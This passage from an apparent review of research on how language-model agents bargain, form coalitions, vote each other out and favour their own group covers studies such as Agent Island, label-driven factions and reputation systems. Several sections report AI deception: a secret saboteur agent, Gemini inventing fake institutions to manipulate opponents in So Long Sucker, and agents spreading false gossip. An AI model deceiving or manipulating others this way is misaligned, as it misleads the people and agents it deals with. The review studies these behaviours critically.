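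In the final experiment, the voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. The other 83 offers would each have left one group with fewer points, and that group's representative voted against each of them. The veto therefore guaranteed each group its fallback, but it could not produce a better deal because only A could put a plan to the vote. In the example, B kept its 42 points but could not get the 58 it had asked for, or even the 47 from the other compromise.

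A veto is worth more when talks continue after a refusal, as they did in the random-proposer games. In Ali's game a refusal ends the talks, and the threat of refusal doesn't influence a proposer that fails to anticipate it. Another option is to put the requested plan to a vote automatically. In the final experiment, this would have put a mutually beneficial plan to a vote in all 60 games. But Ali didn't test such a rule, and representatives who knew about it might request different plans.

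A veto also protects only the group that holds it. C voted for a plan under which B's group would have lost nine points. Similarly, responders in Okada and Riedl's experiment accepted deals that included them but left a third person with nothing. Those responders were free to care about the third person, though, while C had instructions to pursue its own group's payoff.

One model played all three roles in each of Ali's studies, so they provide no evidence about committees of different models. Payoffs were known, the menus were short, and Ali tested the effect of the numbers on real votes with only one model and only under unanimity. Ali is the sole author, designed each experiment in response to the previous ones, and made no statistical adjustment for the series as a whole. Qwen's perfect voting record is partly due to selection, because Ali used the model only after it cast 12 out of 12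 votes correctly in a screening test. Each voter also saw its own payoff next to its fallback.

### Voters who accept a loss

Voters are less reliable when they have to work out their payoffs themselves. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of projects, each with five issues. The agents took turns making proposals, and a proposal passed with four of the five votes. To vote sensibly, an agent had to add up its private scores for the options in the package and compare the total with its fallback. The researchers called an agreement invalid if an agent had accepted less than its fallback. These are the results of their baseline games, with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before it answers:

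| Model | Reasoning | Agreements | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | off | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | on | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | off | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | on | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | on | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | on | 47.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning almost always reached an agreement, but about two thirds of those agreements were invalid. It would have ranked first on agreement rate alone. The models tested were small and fast, and larger ones may make fewer such errors. But a right to refuse protects a principal only if its agent can recognise a loss, and these models' ability to do so depended heavily on whether they reasoned before voting.

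One of the five agents secretly wanted the talks to fail. After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another and carried the ratings into the next game. They could identify the saboteur within a few games, but results didn't improve significantly until their instructions explained how to use the ratings. That explanation raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points. Similarly, Ali's proposers could see the full table of payoffs but made poor use of it until the prompt summarised it.

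A high agreement rate can also hide a deal's effects on outsiders. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates trade talks among six countries. When an importer promises one supplier a larger share of its market, the other suppliers' shares shrink in proportion. If three suppliers have 40, 30 and 30 percent, and the importer promises the largest one 60 percent, the other two fall to 20 percent each without having had any say. A deal can also disappoint the countries that signed it, for example if the exporter lacks the capacity to deliver.

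Agents that simply reasoned step by step reached agreement 75 percent of the time, but scored only 57.1 on an index of economic health after the deals took effect. An agent that kept records of its opponents and the results of earlier deals scored 68.8.

### Agents that choose their own groups

In most of these games, the group was fixed and the agents chose a plan. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let agents choose their groups instead. They used two agents each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, in versions from 2024. The six agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The researchers modelled this as a hedonic game, which they call the LLM Coalition Formation Game. A group's value is

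$$v(S) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\max_{i \in S} c_{ik} \;-\; 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is agent $i$'s score in skill $k$, and $d$ is the number of skills. The sum rewards a group for having at least one expert in each skill, and the last term subtracts the coordination overhead. The members share the value equally.

In each episode, one agent at a time could move to another group, until no agent wanted to move or 30 rounds had passed. Each of the six methods had 400 episodes. With plain prompts, 41.8 percent of episodes ended in a Nash-stable arrangement, in which no agent would rather move. A general request to think step by step raised this to 58.4 percent. A structured prompt, which had the agents compare skills, likely performance and coordination costs before answering, raised it to 73.2 percent.

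The formula doesn't support those figures. In the researchers' worked example, agent 1 has skill scores of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40, and agent 2 has 0.40, 0.65 and 0.30. Agent 1's payoffs are

$$\text{alone: } \frac{0.68+0.30+0.40}{3} - 0.15 = 0.31$$
$$\text{with agent 2: } \frac12\left(\frac{0.68+0.65+0.40}{3} - 0.15 \times 2^{1.3}\right) \approx 0.10$$

Guo and colleagues use the example to show that a pair is better than a group of three, in which each member gets about 0.02. But agent 1 does three times as well alone as in the pair, and the other two agents are also better off alone.

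The same is true of the six agents in the experiment. By the formula, each would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in a pair. Even two agents with perfect scores in every skill would get only 0.32 each, and larger groups do worse. The only Nash-stable arrangement is therefore for every agent to be alone. Yet with the structured prompt, the agents formed 2.8 groups on average. Since every episode has at least one group, at most 36 percent of episodes could have ended with all six agents alone. The figure of 73.2 percent therefore cannot be the share of episodes that were stable according to the formula.

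To measure stability, the researchers asked every agent at the end of each episode whether it would prefer each alternative arrangement. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. An arrangement counted as stable if no agent said it would rather move. This test measures the models' stated preferences, so an arrangement could count as stable even if the formula penalized joining one of its groups.

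The agents may have had good reason to stay. Groups also answered 81 percent of questions correctly with the structured prompt, compared with 72 percent with plain prompts. But if the agents cared about answering correctly, the formula doesn't describe their preferences, and theorems that rely on it can't explain which groups they formed.

Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends mainly on preference consistency, the probability that an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It was 0.64 with plain prompts and 0.86 with the structured one. If an arrangement depends on five close decisions and ten easy ones, and agents answer consistently 86 percent of the time on the close ones and 98 percent on the easy ones, the researchers' lower bound for the probability of stability is

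$$0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.35$$

The factor of 0.90 is the share of episodes with consistent answers that reached stability in the same experiment, so the bound isn't an independent prediction. The observed rates rose with consistency, but partly because of how the researchers measured stability. An agent that keeps changing its answer is more likely to say at some point that it wants to move. The researchers also argue that consistency matters more than choosing well, but their data can't separate the two because consistency and the quality of the choices were almost perfectly correlated across the five methods they compared.

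Other simulations assign agents the roles of real organisations, which makes it harder to tell what the models themselves contribute. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), agents represented 13 actors, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, based on documentary records. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both the US and Chinese sides. When agents were told to seek partners on the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The original split may reflect the records more than any preference the model has. The same caution applies to *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates Belgian coalition talks with agents steered to stay true to their parties.

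### When people believe a partner is an AI

Agents will bargain with people too, and people may treat them differently from other people. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this with 2,234 participants in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points by majority agreement, ten times. Each player saw the others labelled as human or AI, but all were people. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to the label, not about how well models bargain.

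In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18 percent less than players presented as human. They were in 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for players presented as human, and this difference accounted for 29 percent of the earnings gap. The other 71 percent came from worse terms in the agreements that included them. Players with one opponent of each label offered less to the one labeled AI from the start. Those presented as human offered that opponent 2.4 points on average and offered the one labeled human 3.3.

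Half of the design tested whether an agent benefits from representing a person. The instructions described the AI as acting independently in some groups and on behalf of a human in others. The gap was £0.160 per round in the independent groups and £0.148 in the others, a difference well within the margin of error.

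## Alliances, removals and group labels

Excluding someone was optional for the groups in the last section, but players in an elimination game must vote one of themselves out every round. Each player therefore needs allies who will vote for someone else. Researchers use these games to study how language models form alliances, whom they remove and whether they favour models like themselves. Such favouritism would matter in a negotiation between companies, because two agents built on models from the same provider can represent companies with opposing interests.

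### Seven players and a jury

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, based a game on the television series *Survivor*. Seven different language models play under anonymous names. There are five elimination rounds, each with three steps:

1. Each remaining player picks another for a private conversation.
2. Everyone makes a public pitch for staying in the game.
3. Everyone votes in private, and the player with the most votes is out. Chance breaks ties.

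The last two players then make final pitches, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player therefore has to remove its rivals without turning them against it.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent, when chance alone would give it one in seven. To compare models that had faced different opponents, Murphy gave each model $i$ a skill $\lambda_i$ such that

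$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where the sum covers all seven players. GPT-5.5's estimated skill was 5.64, and the next best model, GPT-5.2, had 3.10. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win $5.64/11.64$, or 48 percent, of its games.

Players that expected this would have voted GPT-5.5 out early, as the weaker players in Vinacke and Arkoff's board game united against the strongest one. But the players were anonymous, so the others couldn't look up GPT-5.5's record and would have had to notice its skill during the game.

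Murphy reprints parts of one game in which pacts played a large role. In the first round, players XTFR and ZJLW agreed not to vote for each other. By the third round, XTFR had a similar pact with PXBB. A fourth player, QSZX, pointed out that XTFR and PXBB were using nearly identical phrases and accused them of being a voting bloc. XTFR, ZJLW and PXBB all voted for QSZX and gave the accusation as a reason. QSZX had thought it also had a pact with PXBB. QSZX's main ally went out in the next round. When only XTFR, ZJLW and PXBB were left, XTFR and PXBB voted out ZJLW, and PXBB won the jury's vote.

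In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, three allies can stay together because they fear being removed next. That couldn't happen in this game, because the rules required one of the three to be removed. One game is also too few to tell how common such alliances are. Murphy warns that the models might behave differently when more is at stake, since they gained nothing by winning.

### Votes for the same provider

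Murphy also tested whether jurors favoured finalists from their own provider, using about 1,800 votes from finals between models from different providers. After adjustment for the general popularity of each provider's models, jurors from a finalist's own provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back it than other jurors were (95 percent interval 4.7 to 11.8). The other jurors include some who share a provider with the rival finalist, so the difference would be a little smaller if the comparison used only neutral jurors.

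The estimates differ widely between providers. The p-value in the last column is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no preference.

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from jurors of the same provider | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.13 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.12 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.18 |

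Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. The evidence for Google and xAI is weak, although Murphy describes the preference as concentrated among all three companies. Google's p-value implies a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Anthropic's margin is about 5 points, so a preference of 8 or 9 points is possible for Anthropic too.

The preference is much too small to explain GPT-5.5's success. Suppose two finalists are equally popular and one of the five jurors leans towards its own provider by 15.7 points. That juror decides the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. Its lean therefore adds about 6 points to the favoured finalist's chance of winning. Murphy didn't test whether models also spared players from their own provider in the elimination rounds.

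### Games that reward betrayal

Other games with alliances and removals provide weaker evidence. Like Agent Island, the *Elimination Game Benchmark* has public and private talks, alliances, votes that remove players until two are left, and a jury of eliminated players. Its description explains how to test models' social reasoning and deception, but doesn't report whether the models favour their own provider.

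Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, who created the power index, also devised the four-player game So Long Sucker with Hausner and John Nash. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (Sharan, 2024) describes it as a game of temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal. In January 2026, the blog post *So Long Sucker* reported the results of 162 games played by four language models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67 percent of the short games and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9 percent. In longer games, GPT-OSS won 10 percent and Gemini won the other 90 percent.

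These numbers should be treated with caution. A follow-up article, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, describes the original study as 146 games and puts Gemini's share of the complex games at 70 percent. It reports that Gemini invented fake institutions to manipulate its opponents. This worked on other models but apparently not on people, since the 605 humans who played against the models won 88.4 percent of the time. If each of them faced three models, they would win 25 percent of the time by chance. Players must betray others to win, so the game can show how well a model deceives its allies but not whether it would deceive them if it had a choice.

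Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, has a similar tension. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) explains that players start out roughly equal and need allies to get ahead, but alliances fall apart because only one player can win. Players make deals in private, and the deals are not binding.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models in this game by having each one play France in 20 games against the same opponents. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with the other players even though it usually built up a large military. This is unusual because players often unite against a strong rival. Without negotiations, o3 scored 3.1 points higher than the model Kimi-K2, a statistically significant lead that shrank to 0.65 points when negotiations were allowed. The paper suggests that o3 does better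 when it has no promises to keep, but both estimates are so uncertain that the change in its lead could easily be due to chance.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in players' messages from games between people. All eight had weak positive correlations with the number of supply centres a player gained in a year. The two highest were 0.24 for discussing specific moves and 0.20 for building rapport. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains, because players who are doing well may have more to discuss.

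### Factions that follow a label

The players in all these games compete. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents also split into groups when they share a goal. It cites an August 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described about 700 of 1,200 agents joining a collective effort nobody had designed. The paper's own experiments are on factionalism, in which a group of agents splits into clusters that follow a shared label.

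The researchers formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it with a short message to two others of its choice. There were two games:

- In Leader Election, the group succeeded if at least three quarters of the agents voted for the same leader.
- In Exclusion, the agents voted to remove one another. A removal took about two thirds of the votes, and the group succeeded once it had shrunk to the size of its smallest family.

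No agent had a private goal or gained if its own family did well. The researchers varied only what the agents knew about each other. Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true names, and some saw false names that the researchers had shuffled among the agents.

To find factions, Del Giudice and colleagues drew an agreement graph, in which an arrow from agent $i$ to agent $j$ shows how often $j$ went along with $i$:

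$$w(i \to j) = \frac{\text{rounds after which } j \text{ voted as } i \text{ had}}{\text{rounds in which } i \text{ wrote to } j}$$

If A writes to B in four rounds, and after three of those rounds B votes the same way as A in the next one, the weight is 0.75. The researchers then compared the average weight for pairs of agents with the same label to the average for pairs with different labels. In labelled Exclusion groups of nine with equal families, for example, the same-label average was 4.7 times as high.

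A second measure tests whether the whole group splits along the labels. An algorithm sorts the agents into clusters that agree a lot with each other, using the number of matching votes instead of the rate. An alignment score, the adjusted mutual information, then compares the clusters with the labels:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{I_{\max} - E[I]}$$

Here $I$ is how much an agent's cluster reveals about its label, $E[I]$ is the amount expected by chance, and $I_{\max}$ is the most it could reveal. The score is 1 if the clusters match the labels exactly and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers counted a setting as factional only if it passed two statistical tests on each measure.

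The researchers ran each of 36 settings 50 times. Factions appeared in all 24 settings with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them. The table shows the range of average alignment scores, including those from a further test in which the researchers replaced family names with colours and shuffled them.

| Label that agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
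| True family name | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| False family name | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Shuffled colour | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

When the labels were false, the agents mostly clustered by those labels rather than by their true model families. Colour labels also divided the groups, even though colours carry no reputation. The pattern remained without Gemma, so that family alone doesn't explain it.

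Some of these clusters could have arisen without loyalty or favouritism. The agents had to agree on a name, and a visible label gave them an easy way to start, such as removing the teal agents first. If the agents used labels this way, it didn't make agreement easier. On average, labelled groups needed 30 percent more rounds and generated 55 percent more text, and their success rate was 81 percent, compared with 96 percent without labels. The figures for rounds and success leave out the Exclusion groups of 25, which rarely succeeded with or without labels (8 of 100 runs without them and none with them).

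The voting rules allow factions to block a decision. In a group of nine with three families of three, electing a leader takes seven votes, so a family that sticks to its own candidate can stop the other six agents from electing anyone. In Exclusion, the first removal takes six votes, so two families can remove the third one agent at a time. The two remaining families then have three agents each, and the next removal takes four votes, so neither can remove anyone alone. Most groups of nine got past these obstacles, since labelled groups succeeded 96 percent as often as unlabelled ones in Leader Election and 89 percent as often in Exclusion. With 12 agents, the figures were 86 and 61 percent.

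Labels also made groups less accurate on questions with a right answer. When agents discussed difficult science questions and elected a leader whose answer counted for the group, labelled groups were right about 10 percent less often. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family names from the agents but keeping a record of them in the system that coordinates the agents.

### Provider preference without labels

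The two main studies seem to disagree. In Agent Island, jurors favoured players from their own provider even though the players had anonymous names. Del Giudice and colleagues found no factions among agents without labels.

The disagreement may come partly from differences in measurement. All 12 average alignment scores for unlabelled groups were slightly above zero. If the hidden families had no effect, about half should have been below zero. The agents may therefore have leaned slightly towards their own family, but too little to pass the tests for a faction. A preference like the one Murphy found, which changes about one vote in twelve, could also be too small to split a group into clusters.

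Another analysis by Del Giudice and colleagues supports this. They measured how much probability a model gave to the votes of agents from its own family and from other families. In unlabelled Leader Election groups, GPT-OSS gave its own family's votes about 10 percent more probability per token (a word or part of a word). In Exclusion, Gemma gave its own family's votes 16 to 26 percent more. But when another model replaced Gemma, GPT-OSS no longer gave its own family's votes more probability in Leader Election.

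Writing style could explain how agents favour their own model family when identities are hidden. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models gave slightly more probability to messages from their own family, whether or not they saw labels. The gap was at most about 7 percent per character. At that rate, it multiplies to a factor of about 1,000 over 100 characters, so a long pitch could contain a usable clue. They also cite earlier studies in which language models grading texts preferred their own. Agent Island's jurors had a similar task, since they judged who had made the better case. In Leader Election no candidate was better than the others, so style had less opportunity to affect the vote.

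The label experiments count against style as the whole explanation. Each family in those experiments was made up of copies of one model, while Agent Island never used the same model twice in a game. Copies should sound more alike than two different models from one provider, but they didn't form factions without labels.

Private incentives are a less likely cause, because the jurors in Agent Island had already lost when they voted and gained nothing by helping a model from the same provider. Only one player can win Agent Island, while the agents in the label experiments succeeded or failed together. This competition could still have mattered earlier, by giving players a reason to form alliances that they later remembered.

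The studies also tested different models. Agent Island included many closed models, and only OpenAI's had a clear preference. Del Giudice and colleagues tested small open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which was among those that leaned towards their own family without labels. The shared link to OpenAI may be a coincidence, given how easily that lean disappeared.

Jurors may also have remembered how individual players had treated them. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows that this can look like group bias. Eight agents in two groups shared points for ten rounds, and they still favoured members of their own group after Chen hid the group labels. When Chen also gave the candidates new names, the favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of 15 OpenAI models, which indicates that the agents had been recognising individuals. In Agent Island, players kept their names for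 the whole game, so if models from the same provider tend to become allies early, the jury's preference may reflect those alliances.

Style and remembered alliances are the most plausible of these explanations, and both could contribute. Having another model rewrite the final pitches before the jurors read them would test style directly. Murphy's logs also contain the private conversations, so one could check whether the preference remains among jurors who had no pact with either finalist.

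### What agents have seen their group do

Chen mainly wanted to separate the effect of a group label from the effect of experience. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. Chen measured favouritism as the first share minus the second. In one version, the agent had to give away all ten points, as in the earlier studies of arbitrary groups that Chen reviews. In the other, it could keep some for itself.

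| Model | Effect of the label when giving is free | Effect of the label when giving is costly | Added by ten rounds of history when giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Across the OpenAI models, the typical effect of a label alone fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep the points. History then had a larger effect than the label, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models. History also affected how agents treated strangers with a group label.

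Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. After seeing a history in which each group favoured itself, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own group 9 points more than the other. When everyone in the history had shared equally, the difference was close to zero. When its own group had favoured the other group, Terra gave the other group 9 points more. All 15 OpenAI models changed direction in this way, though by different amounts. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no fixed preference for their own group.

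GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly in live play. For Astra, this seems to depend on how the game starts. It opened with an even split, so it saw only even splits. When Chen showed it an invented history of favouritism, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.8 points in the same test. It copied generosity towards the other group more strongly, favouring that group by 3.2 points after seeing its own group do so.

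An individual's record can outweigh group membership. In one invented history, each group generally favoured its own members, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and one outsider had been generous. With the labels hidden, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the member of their own group. So an agent that its negotiating partners treat as an outsider can sometimes earn a place through its conduct, if they can keep track of that conduct.

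Agents on most models also rarely switched groups. Chen made 2,304 free offers to switch, including offers to join richer groups. On eight of the 15 OpenAI models nobody accepted, and on six others at most 10 percent did. Some weaker models accepted much more often when the richest other group invited them, with 93 percent of GPT-4o agents and all GPT-4o-mini agents accepting. On most models, the new group then treated the newcomer as a stranger. When agents divided ten points between an established member and a newcomer, they gave about 9 to the established member and 1 to the newcomer.

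This could make exclusion more stable than in the discount game, where an excluded buyer can win back a partner by offering a better split. But Chen's offers didn't include a larger payment, so refusing to move may simply have been sensible. Rich groups also favoured their own members less than poor ones did.

Bad treatment made agents much more willing to leave. On 14 of the 15 models, 92 to 100 percent of agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to switch groups after two named members of their own group had targeted them for five rounds while the rest went along. An apology or repayment helped repair the relationship, but a public reprimand from the rest of the group worked best on nearly all the models.

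Chen's results come from only four to eight groups per condition, and the exact wording of the prompt mattered for smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini from 3.8 points to about zero. For the nine strongest models that showed the effect, history added more than 2 points under all four wordings.

Whether giving lowers the giver's own payoff also matters for interpreting the label experiments. The agents in Leader Election and Exclusion lost none of their own payoff by siding with agents who shared their label, although their group failed more often. If each had represented a principal with money at stake, the label alone might have mattered less, and the behavior they had seen from each other might have mattered more.

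### Wrong answers from similar agents

Favouritism can also affect whose information an agent believes. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas (short descriptions of a person). After an agent answered a question correctly on its own, it heard two different wrong answers, one from an agent with a similar persona and one from an agent with a very different persona. Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, agents switched to the similar agent's answer more often than to the other agent's.

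The researchers then presented the same wrong answer from either a similar or a dissimilar agent, and the similar agent was still more persuasive. Without the personas, the difference was close to zero, as with the labels in the cooperative games. When outnumbered three to one, a similar agent giving a wrong answer also had more influence than a dissimilar one.

The bias was stronger on subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate to begin with. Across 57 subjects, the correlation between accuracy and bias was −0.70, so accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in bias between subjects. Telling GPT-4o to judge arguments only on their logic reduced the bias more than either of two more elaborate prompts did.

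Lei and colleagues interpret this as loyalty overriding facts, but the agents had been told to play a particular kind of person and may have been acting out how such a person would respond. A similar persona is also a less arbitrary reason for trust than a colour, since it can suggest relevant knowledge. Either way, an agent in a negotiation could accept a false claim because the source resembles the agent.

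### Humans as the other group

If agents favour their own group, they might treat AI agents as "us" and humans as "them". *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 agents. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Option 1 favoured the first recipient most, option 13 favoured the second most, and option 7 treated them equally. The task had three versions, which differed in how many points one recipient lost for each point the other gained.

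When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was close to 7. When the first recipient was from the agent's own group and the second was from another group of AI agents, the averages fell to 4.67, 4.17 and 2.84 across the three versions. In the version with an average of 4.17, option 4 gives 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other, while option 7 gives each 12. The bias was smallest when one side gained 2 points and the other lost 4, and largest when one side gained 4 and the other lost only 2.

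When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared. The averages were 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95, not significantly different from those for choices within a single group. Godazgar and colleagues found the reverse in people, who gave worse terms to partners they believed to be AI.

The equal treatment depended on the agents believing that the others were human. When the researchers led them to doubt this, the bias returned in all three versions. With the strongest intervention, the bias in two of the three versions was larger than the bias between groups of AI agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly but apply it only when they think they are dealing with a human.

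The humans in the other group existed only as descriptions, and the agents gave away points that they could not keep. Chen found that labels have their largest effect under those conditions. The bias between groups of AI agents might therefore shrink if the agents had to give away points they could otherwise keep. It is harder to predict whether they would still treat humans equally, because they also gave up nothing to do so in these tests.

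## Why a language-model agent may be easy to leave out

The mathematics of coalition games is the same whether a player is a person or a program, so anyone who thinks language-model agents are especially easy to exclude has to show that they tend to hold weak positions or play them badly. A player is easy to leave out if the others don't need it, can't rely on its promises, can mislead it, or have nothing to fear when it objects. Language-model agents might meet all four conditions, because anyone can start another copy of the same model, many agents lose their memory when a conversation ends, some take the first offer they get, and they may be instructed to be agreeable.

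The premises lead to different bad outcomes. The others have little reason to include a player they don't need or can't trust, but they may benefit more from including one they can mislead or pressure, on terms that are bad for that player.

### One copy among many

Suppose A owns a database and needs one agent to clean it, which would create a benefit of 1. Nine copies of the same model, working for nine different principals, offer to do the job. This is the one-seller market with nine competing players. A loses nothing if any one copy leaves, so the core gives A the whole benefit. The Shapley value gives A 0.9 and each copy about 0.011. In Guo and colleagues' formula for group value, adding a second copy to a one-agent group lowers the group's value by 0.22, because the copy adds coordination costs but no new skill.

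This arithmetic applies only if the agent contributes nothing but the language model's skill. In the discount game, each agent brings its company's order, so three copies that represent three companies are as hard to replace as the companies are. Copies are also scarce if A has nine jobs and each copy has the computing power for only one. The premise is therefore strongest for agents hired to do a task and weakest for agents that control a vote, a budget or a stock of goods. The claim that people or agents actually drop a partner because an identical one is available is an inference from the bargaining model.

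The copies could also bargain jointly, with all nine refusing to work unless A deals with them as a unit. A then can't get the job done without them, so the Shapley value gives A 0.5 and each copy about 0.056, five times as much as before. Joint bargaining helps the copies only because they are substitutes. If the job needed A and all nine copies, each copy would get 0.1 by bargaining separately but only about 0.056 as part of a unit, because nine separate vetoes count for more than one.

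A can try to break up the alliance by offering one copy 0.1 to work alone, which would nearly double that copy's payoff and leave A with 0.9. The copies could agree to refuse after checking each other's code, but only if their instructions matched. Copies also don't act as a bloc just because they are copies, as Del Giudice and colleagues found with unlabelled groups. If the principals compete with each other, a joint refusal could be a form of collusion.

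### Promises, records and second chances

A promise is more credible if the agent making it has something to lose by breaking it. An agent that deletes its memory after each deal, or can return under a new name, may have little to lose. One remedy is to let other agents keep a record of its deals.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with public gossip. In their main game, agents met in pairs, and one of them could pay a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. No pair met twice, so nobody could repay a favour directly. Agents alternated between giving and receiving. Suppose that everyone helps an agent as long as it has never refused to help, and that nobody helps it after that. Helping now and in every later turn is worthwhile if

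$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2} \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If helping costs 1 and is worth 4, an agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.25. Like an agreement to divide a market, this arrangement fails if selfish players know which round is the last. A principal who sets up an agent for a single deal puts it in exactly this position.

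Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped in 8 and 36 percent of rounds. With gossip, in which the recipient sent everyone a description and evaluation of the giver's action, the rates rose to between 60 and 100 percent. Each figure comes from five runs, and the results for three of the models varied widely between runs.

Bad reputations did lead to exclusion. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped and never spoke, the others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals spread. The researchers also tested two attackers that praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience and so still earned more than the attackers. A similar check slowed the spread of false claims in Nakamura and colleagues' scheduling task.

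*CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation in games where each player gains by being selfish. Reputation, in the form of records of how players had treated others, was much less effective than repeated play with the same partner. In the reputation games, 58 percent of the agents' explanations for their choices mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended. Agents even cooperated less with players that had cooperated in the previous round than with players that had no record yet.

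The difference may arise because Zhu's agents received a judgement along with the facts. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and didn't explain which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. *CoopEval* gave agents a history to interpret, and adding information about whom a player had dealt with made the results slightly worse. An agent may therefore gain little from a spotless record if its partners can't tell what the record means.

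A bad record is clearer, and offenders in Chen's experiments struggled to recover from one. An agent mistreated by members of its own group later divided ten points between an offender and an uninvolved member of the other group. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, it gave the offender about zero. On the stronger models, the victim was still giving offenders about zero by round 30, even if the offenders had apologised, returned the points or received a public reprimand.

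The one partial exception was on GPT-5.6 Terra, where a group member caught cheating in a tournament also got nothing, but a cheater who shared the prize with the group got 5.6 points. Sharing winnings can therefore restore some goodwill, at least on that model. Chen's offenders had no chance to be generous over many rounds, and the agent in Zhu and colleagues' study never changed its behaviour, so neither experiment shows whether a long period of good conduct would be enough.

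These experiments also weaken the claim that language models can't build a reputation. The agents had permanent names, and the software gave them a written history each time they acted. Without the names and the history, the same model would be a stranger in every round. Chen's tests suggest that a new name would free an offender from its record, but an honest agent given a new name would lose the trust it had built and get the same poor terms as Chen's newcomers.

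An agent's reliability also depends on the company it represents. A partner needs to know that the company will honour what its agent signs and won't replace the agent with one that takes a different view. A good memory doesn't give an agent the authority to bind the company. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial solution, a Google payment protocol that uses cryptographically signed mandates to authorise an agent's purchases. But the protocol only covers payments, which are simpler than a promise to support someone in a later vote. Others may plausibly avoid agents that lack such authority, but these experiments didn't test that.

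### Promises that nobody enforces

An agent can also be left out of a deal because it trusts a promise that is later broken. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents that bought and sold for their users. The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the seller could still promise it to someone else. The researchers ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, then copied them and let one of five models take over 20 of the agents for a week.

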